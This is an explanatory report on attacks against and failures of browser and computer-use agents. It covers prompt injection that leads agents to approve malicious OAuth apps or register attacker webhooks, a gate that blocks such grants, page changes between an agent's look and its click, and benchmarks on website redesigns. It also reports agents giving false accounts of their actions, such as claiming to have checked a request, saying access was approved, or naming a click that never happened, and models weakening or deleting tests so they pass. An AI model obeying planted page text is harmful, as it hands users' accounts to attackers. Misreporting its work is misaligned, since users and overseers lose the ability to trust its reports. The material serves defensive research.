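Suppose the woman with the electricity bill wants a budgeting app to read her bank transactions. She could give the app her bank password, but it could then do anything she can. Many services instead use OAuth, a standard that gives an outside application limited access to an account with its owner's approval (Hardt, 2012, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*). The app sends her to a consent screen, a page on the bank's own website that names the app and the permissions it wants, known as the scope. If she approves, the bank gives the app a token, which works like a separate key to her account.

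The app doesn't need her session, so it can keep reading her transactions after she signs out and turns off her laptop. Changing her password doesn't stop it either, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026), an alert from IC3, the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime. To stop it, she has to know the app is there and remove it in her account's security settings.

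A webhook is an address to which a service sends data about events in an account. On GitHub, for example, a programmer registers an address once, and GitHub sends data there whenever a chosen event occurs, such as someone adding code to a project (GitHub's *About webhooks* lists other uses). If an attacker gets his own address registered, the service will send him the account's events until someone notices and deletes it. Device-bound session credentials don't protect against either attack, because the attacker doesn't need the user's cookie.

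Criminals already trick people into granting account access through consent screens. IC3 describes attackers who, since late 2025, have contacted prominent people and their families while posing as officials, journalists or event planners. The victim follows a link, signs in on the real website of a company such as Google or Microsoft, and approves a malicious app on a genuine consent screen. The attacker doesn't need the password or the second factor.

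An attacker can also get a browser agent to press the approval button. SquareX, the security company that had criticised Comet's built-in extensions, demonstrated this before Hossen did. In SquareX's *Browser AI Agents*, an agent doing a research task gave a malicious app full access to the user's Google Drive. IT Brew's *AI browsers are here, and so are attackers* (2025) describes a similar video in which Comet let a file-sharing app read the user's Google account and email. SquareX sells software that blocks such approvals, and a single recording can't show how often an agent makes this mistake.

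### What Hossen tested

Hossen ran the attack repeatedly under different conditions. He used Browser Use, the open-source framework in SquareX's demonstration, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The agents visited a web server on his own machine, which hosted the attacker's text on one origin and the user's account on another.

In the consent scenario, a support engineer asks the agent to summarise a page about whether a billing export is ready. An attacker has planted text on that page. On a separate consent screen, an app called Billing Export Helper requests access to an account called Billing Workspace. The engineer has not mentioned the app, the account or any approval.

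In the webhook scenario, the user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in an integration guide. She doesn't say where the account's billing events should go, and the attacker has put his own address in the guide.

The server recorded each approval or registration that took effect, so the results don't depend on the agent's report of its actions. Without a defence, the unauthorised action completed in all 53 attack runs on the consent screen and all 20 with the webhook, whichever of the two models was used. GPT-5.5 wrote in its final answer that it had checked which app and account the request concerned before approving it. The user had named neither, so it had nothing from her to check the request against.

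When Hossen replaced the attacker's text with harmless text, no agent sent an approval or registration in 92 runs. This suggests that the agents did not take these actions unprompted. In 72 of those runs, however, the page also had no link to the consent screen, so an agent had no obvious way to reach it. The 20 webhook runs are better evidence because the link to the settings page was still there.

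The consent scenario is also a clearer failure than the webhook scenario. A person asked for a summary would have no reason to think the job included giving a new app access to the account. In the webhook scenario, a new employee told to complete the setup tasks in a guide might also have registered the attacker's address. Hossen counts that registration as unauthorised because the user delegated the work without choosing the destination. This is a reasonable security rule but a strict standard for judging the agent.

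More information on the consent screen did not prevent approvals. In all 53 approvals, the screen displayed a code containing the word "privileged". Hossen also tested a version with an instruction to review the app, the account and the code before approving, and Haiku approved the request in all ten of its attack runs.

The attack's success depended on the model and the wording. In a separate set of tests, the older GPT-5.4 approved the request in four of ten runs, while Haiku approved it in all ten on the same pages. When the text was less direct and less prominent, GPT-5.4 never approved the request and Haiku did so four times in ten. The attack's perfect success rate in the main experiment therefore applies to the one effective text used in each scenario. The lower rates are only mildly reassuring, because an attacker would also use the most effective text they could find.

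### Why the web's existing defences don't help

Websites have two standard defences against approvals that the user did not intend, but neither helps here because each checks for something that is absent when an agent approves access. One of them, the form token, fails because the agent submits the service's real form, which includes the token.

The other defence is against clickjacking, in which an attacker places an invisible copy of the consent screen over his own page. The user thinks she is clicking a harmless button but actually presses "Approve". In *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, the IETF, which maintains many internet standards, requires services to prevent this, mainly by stopping other websites from embedding their consent screens. A misled agent opens the consent screen as an ordinary page, so there is no embedding to block.

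*OAuth 2.0 Threat Model and Security Considerations* (Lodderstedt, 2013) describes a similar attack, in which a malicious program fills in consent forms inside the user's signed-in session, and notes that defences against request forgery cannot stop it. That attacker had to run his own software on the victim's device. An attacker who targets a browser agent only has to write something the agent will read, because the user has already installed the software.

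Lodderstedt suggests that a service could ask for the password on the consent form, add a CAPTCHA, or send a one-time code through another channel, such as text message. It could also notify the user after each approval. He leaves services to decide whether the risk justifies the trouble. Hossen's server used none of these measures. Asking for the password helps only if the agent can't enter it, and some agents can now sign in with saved passwords. A code sent by email fails if the agent can read the mailbox, as Comet did in Brave's demonstration. A code sent to the user's phone would at least involve her in the decision, if the message includes a description of what she is approving. A notification comes too late to prevent the grant, but it can still help the user limit the damage.

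### Telling the model the rule

Hossen tried to prevent this by adding an instruction to Haiku's prompt saying that only the user's task could authorise an approval and that text on web pages was untrusted. The instruction also told the model to refuse unrelated approvals and continue with the summary.

Seven of ten attacks still succeeded, and in the other three the agent did not send the request. The instruction also interfered slightly with legitimate use, since the agent completed only nine of ten approvals that the user had requested.

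The same instruction had seemed much more effective on another version of the pages, where only one of ten attacks succeeded. That version contained clues a real website would not provide. Its addresses named the role of each party, and its code marked the attacker's text as untrusted. Its consent screen also used the words "OAuth consent" and "Authorize app", while the neutral version called this an access review. Because the instruction mentioned OAuth and consent, the model may have recognised the words on the screen without understanding that the rule covered any grant of access.

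Hossen changed all these features together, so the results don't show which of them mattered. Ten runs per version is also a small sample, but a gap this wide would occur only about 2% of the time if the two designs were equally easy to attack. Real consent screens probably fall between the two designs, because they tend to use standard OAuth wording but don't label an attacker's text.

A developer who tested only the labelled pages would have concluded that one paragraph in the prompt stopped nine attacks in ten. Tests without the defence would not have shown that the labels mattered, because Haiku approved the request in all ten trials of each version. A result from one page design can therefore reflect how closely the defence's wording happens to match the test's. Testers need to try the same defence on pages that are worded differently and have no labels giving the attack away. They also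 need to include tasks in which the user does want the approval, to check whether the defence blocks legitimate requests.

### How the authority envelope gate works

Hossen then moved the rule out of the prompt and into the service that carries out the approval. He calls this check the authority envelope gate. It works as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, software makes a list of the approvals that the user's task permits. For a consent screen, each entry names an app and an account. For a webhook, it gives the exact address. This list is the envelope.
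2. The service receives the list before the agent has read any web page, so text on a page can't change it.
3. When the agent submits an approval or registration, the service compares the details with the list.
4. If they match an entry, the service completes the action. If anything differs, it returns an error.

The table shows how the gate treats one request, for Billing Export Helper to use the account Billing Workspace, under three different tasks.

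| What the user asked for | What the list permits | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A summary of the billing page | Nothing | Rejected |
| Approval of Billing Export Helper for Billing Workspace | That app and that account | Completed |
| Approval of Billing Export Helper for Billing Workspace Archive | That app and the archive account | Rejected because the account differs |

The last row is a near-miss, in which the app is right but the account is wrong and its name is easily confused with the right one. Haiku submitted the approval for the wrong account in all five runs, and the gate rejected it each time. A list that named only the app would have let those approvals through. GPT-5.5 detected the difference in all eight runs and submitted nothing. It had fallen for every attack in the main experiment, where the user's task gave no app or account to compare with the page. A capable model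 can apparently make the comparison well when the task includes those details.

The agent sent the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs with the gate, and the service rejected it each time. Some agents retried after the error, so the service rejected 103 requests in total. The action completed in all 73 runs in which the user's task had named it.

These perfect scores are partly a result of the set-up. An attack task produced an empty list, the gate covered the only route to the action, and ordinary code checked the action against the list, so a failure would have meant a bug. The useful finding is that the agents were misled as easily as before, but the account was unaffected. A defence that depends on training or instructing the model can't protect the account once the model is misled.

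The 73 successful approvals are weaker evidence of how well the gate would work for ordinary users. In 40 of those runs, Hossen wrote the list himself. In the other 33, a simple program extracted it from the task, but the program recognised only the two sentence patterns used in the experiment. Users phrase requests in many other ways, and a program that misunderstood one could reject an approval the user wanted or permit one she didn't.

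### What the gate doesn't solve

The gate blocked the grant but didn't correct what the agent told the user. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the gate blocked, the agent's final answer told the user to approve the request as a next step. In two others, it falsely said that the access had been approved. Hossen compares the recommendation to a consent phishing message, except that it comes from the user's own assistant. A user who follows it approves the request herself. Hossen recommends that the service tell users directly what it rejected, so that they don't have to rely on the agent's summary.

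The gate also doesn't check the scope against the user's task. Hossen's server compared the submitted scope with the one the app had requested, which the app chooses in OAuth. Suppose the woman asks her agent to connect the budgeting app to her bank account, expecting it to read her transactions. If the app also asks for permission to make payments, the gate lets the request through because the app and account both match her task. Hossen acknowledges that a real system would need to include the scope in the list.

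The gate can also block legitimate work when a task is vague. An agent told to complete the setup tasks in a guide can't register any webhook address it finds there, even a legitimate one, because the user did not give the address. The user has to copy it into the request and start again. In Hossen's experiment, the only addresses that appeared in a guide but not in the user's request were the attacker's, so the experiment doesn't show how often the gate would block legitimate work. An attacker could also direct the agent to another page with a similar effect, if the service had not gated that page.

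The largest obstacle is getting the list to the service. A bank would have to know that an agent was operating the session, which the session cookie doesn't reveal, and receive the user's permissions through a channel that no web page could influence. Hossen's server had both from the start. A company that runs agents on its own internal applications could arrange this today, but for everyone else, agent makers and the websites their agents visit would have to cooperate. SquareX similarly wants the companies that manage business logins to give each agent its own identity. A webhook is easier to protect because the request contains the full address, which the agent's own browser could compare with the list. Protecting a consent screen requires the service's help, because the service holds the details of the app's request.

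### How far the 73 out of 73 applies

Hossen's agents had fewer protections than a commercial product. Their prompt contained nothing about security, they read pages only as text, and the server did not require a second login before an approval. Neither model was among the strongest available by late 2026. The results show that an unprotected agent can fail this way consistently, but not how often a current browser agent would.

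Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, for example, needs the user's explicit permission before granting authorisations or changing permission settings, according to the *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. This applies in every approval mode, even on sites where the user has told Claude it may always act. The extension also checks incoming content for injected instructions and reviews each action before it runs, though *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, also from Anthropic, warns that "the risk is not zero."

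Asking the user returns the decision to her, as the consent screen intended, but it has all the weaknesses of human approval. She may find this prompt easier to judge than the shell commands that Anthropic's testers approved, because she probably knows whether she asked to connect an unfamiliar app to her account. A webhook address would be harder to recognise, and the guide doesn't specify whether registering one counts as granting an authorisation.

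## Pages that change between the agent's look and its click

In Hossen's experiment, misleading text on a page led agents to approve access. An agent can also read a page correctly but press the wrong button if the page changes before the click arrives. In March 2026, Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on pages that changed this way, and all ten made mistakes.

### The gap between looking and clicking

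The framework captures a page several seconds before the agent's click reaches it. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured this gap on ten desktop tasks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23.

Many web pages are still loading adverts, prices and dialogs in the seconds between the agent's look and its click. Jiang and colleagues give the example of the Forbes home page. While the agent is choosing where to click to continue reading, an advert loads and covers part of that spot. The click lands on the advert and opens the advertiser's page. A person would see the advert appear and avoid it. Forbes was not attacking anyone, but a malicious site could time such a change on purpose.

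Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and they first encountered it in operating systems. For example, a program checks that a user may open a certain file, but before the program opens it, an attacker gives the file's name to a different file, so the program opens the wrong one. Operating systems can prevent this by checking and opening the file in a single step that nothing can interrupt. Browsers offer agents no such step, and an agent can't freeze a page while its model generates the next action.

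### When a change becomes an error

Most changes to a page don't affect what the agent is about to do. Jiang and colleagues count a change as a vulnerability only if it meets this condition:

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

- s_c is the state of the page at the time of the check, when the framework captures it for the model.
- s_u is the state of the page at the time of use, when the action reaches it.
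- a is the action, such as a click at certain coordinates.
- Bind(a, s) is the element or value that the action refers to when the page is in state s.

The page has changed, and the same action now affects something else. On the Forbes page, a click at one point would have landed on the magazine's own page at the time of the check and on an advert at the time of use.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish three types of change:

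- **Interface changes** alter which elements are on the page or where they are. Examples include pop-ups, cookie banners, rotating promotions and late-loading adverts that push other content down.
- **Data changes** alter a value, such as a price, a bank balance or the number of items in stock, while the layout stays the same.
- **Expiring state** makes an action invalid after a time limit. A one-time code may expire before the agent submits it. If the agent always takes longer than the code lasts, it can request new codes and fail indefinitely.

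Expired codes are a loose example of this problem, because the agent types the same code into the same box, but the website has stopped accepting it.

Data changes can cost the user money even when the agent clicks the right button. Suppose the woman with the electricity bill asks her agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs $600 or less. At 9:00:00, the framework captures a page showing a price of $500, which is within her limit, so the model decides to buy. At 9:00:04, the airline raises the price to $700. At 9:00:08, the agent clicks "Buy". The button hasn't moved, but it now buys a $700 ticket, so the woman pays $100 more than her limit.

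### What DynWeb found

Jiang and colleagues built the DynWeb benchmark to test these changes. It has nine synthetic pages, including a ticket page with the prices above, and five cases on real websites. The real cases use rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon, Apple's share price on Yahoo Finance, Bitcoin's price on CoinMarketCap, and a Google Sheets document that several people are editing.

The table shows how many cases of each type misled the agents.

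| What the agent receives | How it clicks | Agents | Interface changes (5 cases) | Data changes (7 cases) | Expiring state (2 cases) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Page structure as text | By naming an element | Agent-E | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Text and screenshots | By naming an element | WebVoyager, Browser Use | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Text and screenshots | At coordinates | Midscene | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Screenshots | At coordinates | Six others | 5 | 7 | 2 |

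All the agents that relied on screenshots alone failed every case, but the results for Midscene suggest that how an agent clicks matters more than what it sees. Midscene received the page's structure but clicked at coordinates, so it hit whatever had moved there. If an agent clicks on a named element instead, the click reaches that element even after it moves, and usually fails if the element has disappeared. Naming the element gave no protection against a changed price, because the button was still the correct one and only the price the agent had read was out of date.

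These results show that the agents had no reliable protection, but they don't measure how often such errors happen in ordinary use. The synthetic pages were designed to change while the agent was deciding. Some of the real cases also set a strict standard. For example, an agent asked for Apple's share price failed if the price had changed by the time it answered, although a figure ten seconds old would harm few people.

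In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of how often such changes occur. They recorded an agent on 100 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. The screen changed noticeably between the screenshot and the action in 17.4% of steps, but the area around the agent's target changed in only 1.2% of the actions that had one. On 49 tasks with constantly changing web pages, that figure was 15.9% when the software did not check the target before acting, so the danger depends heavily on the website.

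### Checking the page again before clicking

Jiang and colleagues' defence, pre-execution validation, looks for changes just before the agent acts:

1. When the framework captures the page, it also starts two monitors built into the browser.
2. While the model is deciding, the monitors record any elements that the page adds, removes or resizes. They also record changes to text and to properties that affect what an element does, such as a link's address or whether a button is disabled. They ignore purely cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour.
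3. Immediately before the action, the software reads the record. If it is empty, the action goes ahead. If it contains any change, the software cancels the action and alerts the user.

In the ticket example, the monitors would have recorded the new price at 9:00:04, and the software would have cancelled the purchase.

Jiang and colleagues added this defence to a sample agent from OpenAI and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Every case misled the agent at least once without the defence, and none did with it. Adding a warning about page updates to the agent's prompt made no difference, because the model got no new view of the page before acting.

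The check adds less than 0.05 seconds to each action. About 0.13 seconds pass between the check and the click, compared with about ten seconds between the agent's look and the click, which includes the model's thinking time.

An attacker would have to change the page within that short gap without knowing when it will occur. Jiang and colleagues estimate the chance of success by assuming that the agent's thinking time is equally likely to be anything from a to b seconds. If the gap lasts w seconds, the chance that a single change falls in it is at most w/(b − a), however well the attacker times it. For a thinking time of 10 to 15 seconds and a gap of 0.13 seconds, that limit is 0.13/5, or 2.6%. In tests, an attacker who changed the page after 13 seconds succeeded in two of 1,000 trials, and one who chose a random moment succeeded in three. Changing the page repeatedly wouldn't help, because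 any change before the check would cancel the action.

### False alarms and cancelled actions

This defence cancels the action after any recorded change, wherever it is on the page, so a new advert at the bottom can stop a click at the top. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates can cause unnecessary pauses and alerts, but they don't report how often. Their score counts only whether a change misled the agent, so software that cancelled every action would have scored perfectly. On a finance page whose prices change every few seconds, an agent that takes ten seconds to choose an action might almost never get to click. The user would receive an alert for each cancelled click and might start ignoring them.

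The monitors also can't detect changes inside frames from other origins. This avoids some false alarms from embedded adverts, but the monitors could also miss a change to the text of a payment form supplied by another company.

Xu tested a defence that compares screenshots instead. Just before each click, the software takes a new screenshot and cancels the click if the screen differs too much from what the model saw. The defence stopped all 180 attacks that visibly changed the screen and raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary runs on a quiet desktop. But it stopped almost none of the attacks that changed what a click would do without changing the page's appearance.

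On busy pages, this check made the agent less successful. Su and colleagues tested it on nine tasks involving live dashboards, running each task three times. The agent succeeded in 70.4% of runs without the check and 51.9% with it, because comparing pixels can't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that matters. They also tested their own system, NightWatch, which uses a small model to monitor the screen and assess, for example, whether the agent's target is still there. With NightWatch, the agent succeeded in 81.5% of dashboard runs. Each of these percentages comes from only 27 runs, and across all 49 changing-page tasks, the success rate rose from 39.5% to 44.2% with NightWatch, which is within the normal variation between runs.

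After software cancels an action, it can ask the model for a new one, but the page can change again before the model responds. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, demonstrated this with a task in which an agent had to click a slowly moving balloon. At two pixels per second, the agent's original click hit the balloon in all 100 trials. When the software detected the movement and asked the model for a new click, that click missed every time because the balloon moved too far during the extra seconds. At four pixels per second, both methods always missed, but software that updated only the click's position always hit.

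Updating the position works when the agent should still take the same action. If the ticket now costs $700, the software has to cancel the purchase or run the model again to choose an action. Chen and Wang also wrote separate updates for each task, so a general browser agent couldn't use them unchanged.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could close the remaining gap by letting an agent attach a condition to an action, which browsers don't yet allow. For example, the agent would ask the browser to click "Buy" only if the price was still $500, and the browser would check the price and click in one step.

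### Why nobody may notice

A click on the wrong element usually produces no error. The advertiser's page loads normally, and the airline accepts a valid order for a $700 ticket. In DynWeb's ticket case, the page after the click doesn't show the new price, so the agent has no reason to doubt the purchase when it looks again. It can tell the woman that it bought her ticket within the limit, and she may not discover the mistake until she sees her card statement.

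The agent's report of what it did can also be wrong. In Xu's tests, Claude reported that it had clicked "Place Order" when a different element had received the click. Those attacks required malicious software on the user's computer, but a late-loading advert could cause the same mismatch. In either case, the model may report the button it chose rather than what the click did. Checking the result after each action could reveal some of these errors, though too late to prevent a payment.

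A confirmation prompt helps only if its information is current. Suppose an agent asks a user to approve a $500 ticket and she takes a minute to answer. That minute adds to the time between when the agent reads the price and when it clicks, and the price could rise before she answers. The agent would need to check the price again after she approves.

### Whether newer models close the gap

Newer models are much better at computer tasks, but they don't necessarily look at the screen more often. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured the speed of many agents on 50 OSWorld tasks. At low reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8% and averaged 89.5 seconds and 5.9 rounds of action per task, or about 15 seconds per round. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 87.6% and took about six seconds per round. These times include carrying out the actions and waiting for the screen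 to respond, so the gap between the agent's look and its first action in a round is somewhat shorter.

Astra also performed about three actions per round. It chose all of them based on how the page looked before the first action, so the last click in a round could rely on an older view. When Aggarwal and colleagues made Astra look at the screen after every action, at a higher reasoning effort, its score stayed at 91.6%, but the average task took 183 seconds instead of 127. Developers who want faster agents therefore have a reason to let them look less often.

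Speeding up the software around the model can cause a different timing error. Aggarwal and colleagues cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from two or three seconds to less than 0.03 seconds. Astra then sometimes received a screenshot taken before the program had responded. In one case, it opened a "Save As" dialog, but the screenshot didn't show it, and Astra had to request another 5.8 seconds later. The average task took 99.0 seconds, almost ten seconds longer than before.

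Another approach is to keep watching the screen while the model thinks. Li and Shi (2026), in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*, describe current agents as "blind between screenshots". Their software gives the model written descriptions of what happens in between, and they report that it made many near-impossible tasks solvable across eight models. Su and colleagues tested a version without the software's list of page elements and found no overall improvement, so the benefit may depend on the set-up.

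Faster responses help when the agent has a deadline. Chen and Wang reduced one model's response time by 85.5%, mainly by cutting repeated calls to the model. With eight seconds to respond, the agent went from never succeeding to always succeeding, but with one second, it still failed every time. Even a very fast agent making a purchase would need to check the price at the moment it clicked, because the price can change just before the click arrives.

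## Websites redesigned over time: the TimeWarp benchmark

Websites also change over time as their owners move a search box, rename a button or split one form into two, and an agent that worked on the old design may fail on the new one. In March 2026, Ishmam and Marino released TimeWarp, a benchmark that gives agents the same tasks on six designs of the same websites. One model's success rate varied by almost 19 percentage points depending on the design, while people did equally well on all six.

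### Wrappers that returned the wrong data

Programmers faced this problem in the 1990s with wrappers, programs that extract data such as prices or addresses from web pages. A wrapper typically finds an item by its surroundings, for example by taking whatever text follows the word "Price". After a redesign, it might find nothing, or it might extract the wrong text without reporting an error. According to the survey *Web Data Extraction, Applications and Techniques* (2012), people at first rewrote wrappers by hand each time a page changed, but this became impractical as the number of pages grew.

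*Regression Testing for Wrapper Maintenance* (Kushmerick, 1999) described the problem of automatically checking whether a wrapper still works. Programmers often check software by running it on a known input and comparing the output with a stored answer. This doesn't suit wrappers, because a bookshop's prices can change even when its page design doesn't. Kushmerick's program instead measured how similar the new output was to the expected output, using general features such as the number of words and the proportion of digits. On 27 real websites, it did much better than the standard method.

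Lerman, Minton and Knoblock, in *Wrapper Maintenance* (2003), added more specific patterns. From a list of street addresses, their program could learn that an address starts with a number followed by a capitalised word. To check a wrapper, the program measured how well newly extracted data fitted the patterns, along with general features such as average word length, and calculated:

q = Σ (tᵢ − eᵢ)² / eᵢ

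- tᵢ is the value of feature i in the new data, such as the number of items that fit a pattern.
- eᵢ is the value expected from data extracted when the wrapper was known to work.

A large q means the new data look different from the old. The program reported a fault if q passed a threshold that it should exceed by chance only about once in 1,000 tests.

Lerman and colleagues monitored 27 wrappers for ten months from May 1999. Their monitoring program caught 35 of 37 changes and raised 13 false alarms. One false alarm came from a page of share prices, most of which had fallen on the day the program learned its patterns but risen on the day of the check.

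This method can only detect data that look wrong. Suppose an electricity company redesigns its website and puts last month's payment where the amount due used to be. If the wrapper extracts that payment instead, the method won't detect the error, because the payment is an ordinary sum of money and fits every pattern.

### Stopping or carrying on

A model can avoid that mistake by reading the labels on the page, and it can often find a button that has been moved or renamed. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026) reports that an agent recovered from 67% of errors that would have stopped a script.

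But if an agent picks a wrong substitute, its owner doesn't get the error message that a script would have given. For example, *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) found that when models repaired a company's automated software tests, some passed only because the model had weakened the check or deleted the test.

*REBASE* (Wu, Huang and Zhao, 2026) measured the problem on real updates to nine Android apps, using phone agents that save effort by replaying steps recorded on earlier runs. After an update, a step that no longer worked as intended still acted on something in 62.2% of executions, and the agent didn't notice until three steps later. A small model running on the phone completed 37.6% of tasks with the outdated recordings and 47.7% with no recordings.

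The remedy resembles the old checks on wrappers. Before each recorded step, the software checks that the expected element is present, and afterwards it checks that the expected screen appears. If either check fails, it gets a replacement step from a stronger model. Success rose to 93.8%. However, the screen check comes after the action, so the agent can still press a wrong button once.

### How TimeWarp recreates redesigns

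*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) uses three websites: an encyclopedia modelled on Wikipedia, a news site modelled on the BBC's, and a shop with about 1.18 million products. Each site has six designs. The first five imitate styles from around 2000 to 2025, and the sixth is a plain layout from no particular period. The articles, products and correct answers stay the same, so differences in agents' success between versions of a site come from the design.

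The designs differ in how they look and how people use them. *MAGNET* (2026), a paper on phone agents, calls these changes appearance drift and workflow drift. TimeWarp's oldest encyclopedia design has its search box at the bottom of the page and no table of contents. On the fifth news design, the agent has to click an icon before it can type a search, and the fifth shop design has pop-up adverts.

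TimeWarp has 231 goals, which make 1,386 tasks across the six designs. Many goals require the agent to find information, such as how many sound bars cost less than $150, and some require it to order a product. Ishmam and Marino used 128 goals for training and tested agents on the other 103.

### Results by design and format

Agents received each page in one of four formats:

- **HTML**, the page's code.
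- **Accessibility tree**, a text outline of the page's elements.
- **Plain screenshot.**
- **Labelled screenshot**, on which software has drawn a box around each element and given it an identifier.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by models without any training on TimeWarp.

| Model and format | Design 1 (oldest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (newest) | 6 (plain) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
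| Qwen-3 VL 8B, HTML | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 | 24.3 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, accessibility tree | 20.7 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 23.9 | 23.0 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, labelled screenshot | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 | 11.9 |
| Gemma-3 12B, accessibility tree | 19.7 | 15.2 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 15.8 | 21.7 | 18.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B, labelled screenshot | 7.4 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 14.5 | 11.0 |
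| Gemma-3 12B, plain screenshot | 8.7 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-3 4B, accessibility tree | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 | 20.4 |

People completed 97.1% of the tasks on every design, so none of the designs made the goals impossible. (They didn't try every goal on every design. They first tried each goal on one design, then repeated their failures and some harder goals on all six.)

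Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents relying on screenshots are vulnerable to redesign, probably because a site's appearance changes more than its underlying code. The clearest example is Qwen-3 VL 8B, whose success rate varied between designs by 18.8 points when it received labelled screenshots and by about eight points when it received text.

The evidence from Gemma is weaker. Its success rate varied by 7.4 points with labelled screenshots and 6.5 with the accessibility tree. The relative change was larger with screenshots, where its best result was twice its worst.

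Plain screenshots produced little variation, but Qwen-3 VL 8B completed only 0.6% of tasks with them. TimeWarp's agents had to give an element's identifier to click it or type in it, and plain screenshots don't show these identifiers, which probably explains many of the failures. This requirement also means that TimeWarp didn't test agents that click at coordinates, as many screenshot-based agents do.

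### Training on a single design

Ishmam and Marino's other main finding is that text-based agents become brittle when trained on one design. They trained Qwen-3 4B on a stronger model's successful runs, using different sets of designs. The table shows the percentage of test tasks Qwen-3 4B completed after training on each set.

| Designs used in training | Design 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
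| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| 1 only | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| 5 only | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |
| All six | 39.8 | 35.6 | 40.8 | 36.6 | 34.9 | 38.5 |

Training the agent on the oldest design barely improved its success rate on that design and halved it on the newest. A developer who tested the agent only on the oldest design would have seen a small improvement and missed the drop on the newest.

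Training on five designs worked much better than training on one, even on the sixth design, which the agent had not seen. But the five-design training set also contained about five times as many example runs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from variety. Ishmam and Marino found that adding runs from one design soon stopped helping, but in that test they also trained the agent on less of each run.

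Retraining an agent after each redesign can make it worse at designs it learned earlier. In TimeWarp, agents trained on design 6 and then on design 1 got worse at design 6. A company might redesign its website in stages, with some customers still seeing the old version, so an agent may need to handle both versions.

### One plan for several designs

Collecting training runs by hand is slow because a person has to repeat each task on every design. Ishmam and Marino's method, TimeTraj, needs a person to work on only one design:

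1. A group of models drafts a plan from the goal and its correct answer.
2. A person corrects the plan while using one design and adds checkpoints. The plan might say to search for an article and check its related pages, but not where the search box is.
3. GPT-5 follows the plan on all six designs, and software records what it does.
4. Software discards runs that end with the wrong answer.
5. The small model learns to imitate the remaining runs.

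In a trial with 20 goals, the person spent 27 seconds per goal, compared with almost two minutes for ordinary annotation. GPT-5 completed 757 of the 768 training runs. In a small test without the human corrections, it succeeded in 60% to 70% of runs.

Training on all six designs raised Qwen-3 4B's average success rate from 20.4% to 37.7%, and Llama-3.1 8B's from 0.7% to 27.0%. Llama could barely operate the websites before training, so much of its gain probably came from learning to use a browser at all. A version of Qwen-3 4B that reasons at length before acting got slightly worse, going from 28.8% to 27.4%.

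Training on several designs was not enough on its own. When Qwen-3 4B learned to imitate only GPT-5's actions on all six designs, it completed 18.5% of tasks, fewer than before training. It completed 27.4% when it also imitated GPT-5's written reasoning, and 37.7% when plans and memory notes were added.

The 37.7% figure also comes from new goals on designs the agent had already seen. The test on design 6 after training on the other five better indicates how an agent would handle a future redesign. In that test, success rose from 23.0% to 29.7%.

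Ishmam and Marino also measured the flip rate, the share of goals that an agent completed on at least one design and failed on at least one other. Training lowered it from 75.3% to 63.8%. They treat these mixed results as failures caused by the design, but chance can also produce them. An agent with a 20% chance of completing any goal on any design would have mixed results on about 74% of goals after one attempt per design.

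### Old designs as a substitute for new ones

TimeWarp tests agents on past website designs to estimate how they will handle future changes. Ishmam and Marino recreated the old designs using coding agents and archived pages. They had no archived Wikipedia article page from 2001, so they based theirs on the front page. Their measurements show that features such as layouts that adapt to small screens appear in the right historical order, though the pages are not exact copies.

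A model has probably seen many old web pages in its training data, but it can't have seen a design that doesn't exist yet. However, TimeWarp's designs span about 25 years, and the agent trained on the oldest design did worse as the designs became more modern, so an ordinary redesign may reduce performance less than the largest gaps in the table suggest. TimeWarp also changes many features at once, so it can't isolate the effect of one, while *WebPageBench* (2026) changes a single control at a time.

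A redesign can also help agents. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) gave two models the same tasks on four real releases of each of six desktop programs. Both models did better on the newest release of every program than on the oldest. With the mapping program QGIS, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 33% to 65%. The newer releases had clearer descriptions and single commands for jobs that used to take many steps. The models used programming interfaces instead of the screen, so the result doesn't show whether newer screens are easier for agents.

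### Stronger models on changed interfaces

Ishmam and Marino tested small models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, because they wanted to train many of them. GPT-5, the teacher, had a 98.6% success rate, but its plans came from people and models that knew the answers. The last step of the paper's example plan even states the answer. GPT-5's success rate is therefore not evidence that larger models can handle redesigns on their own.

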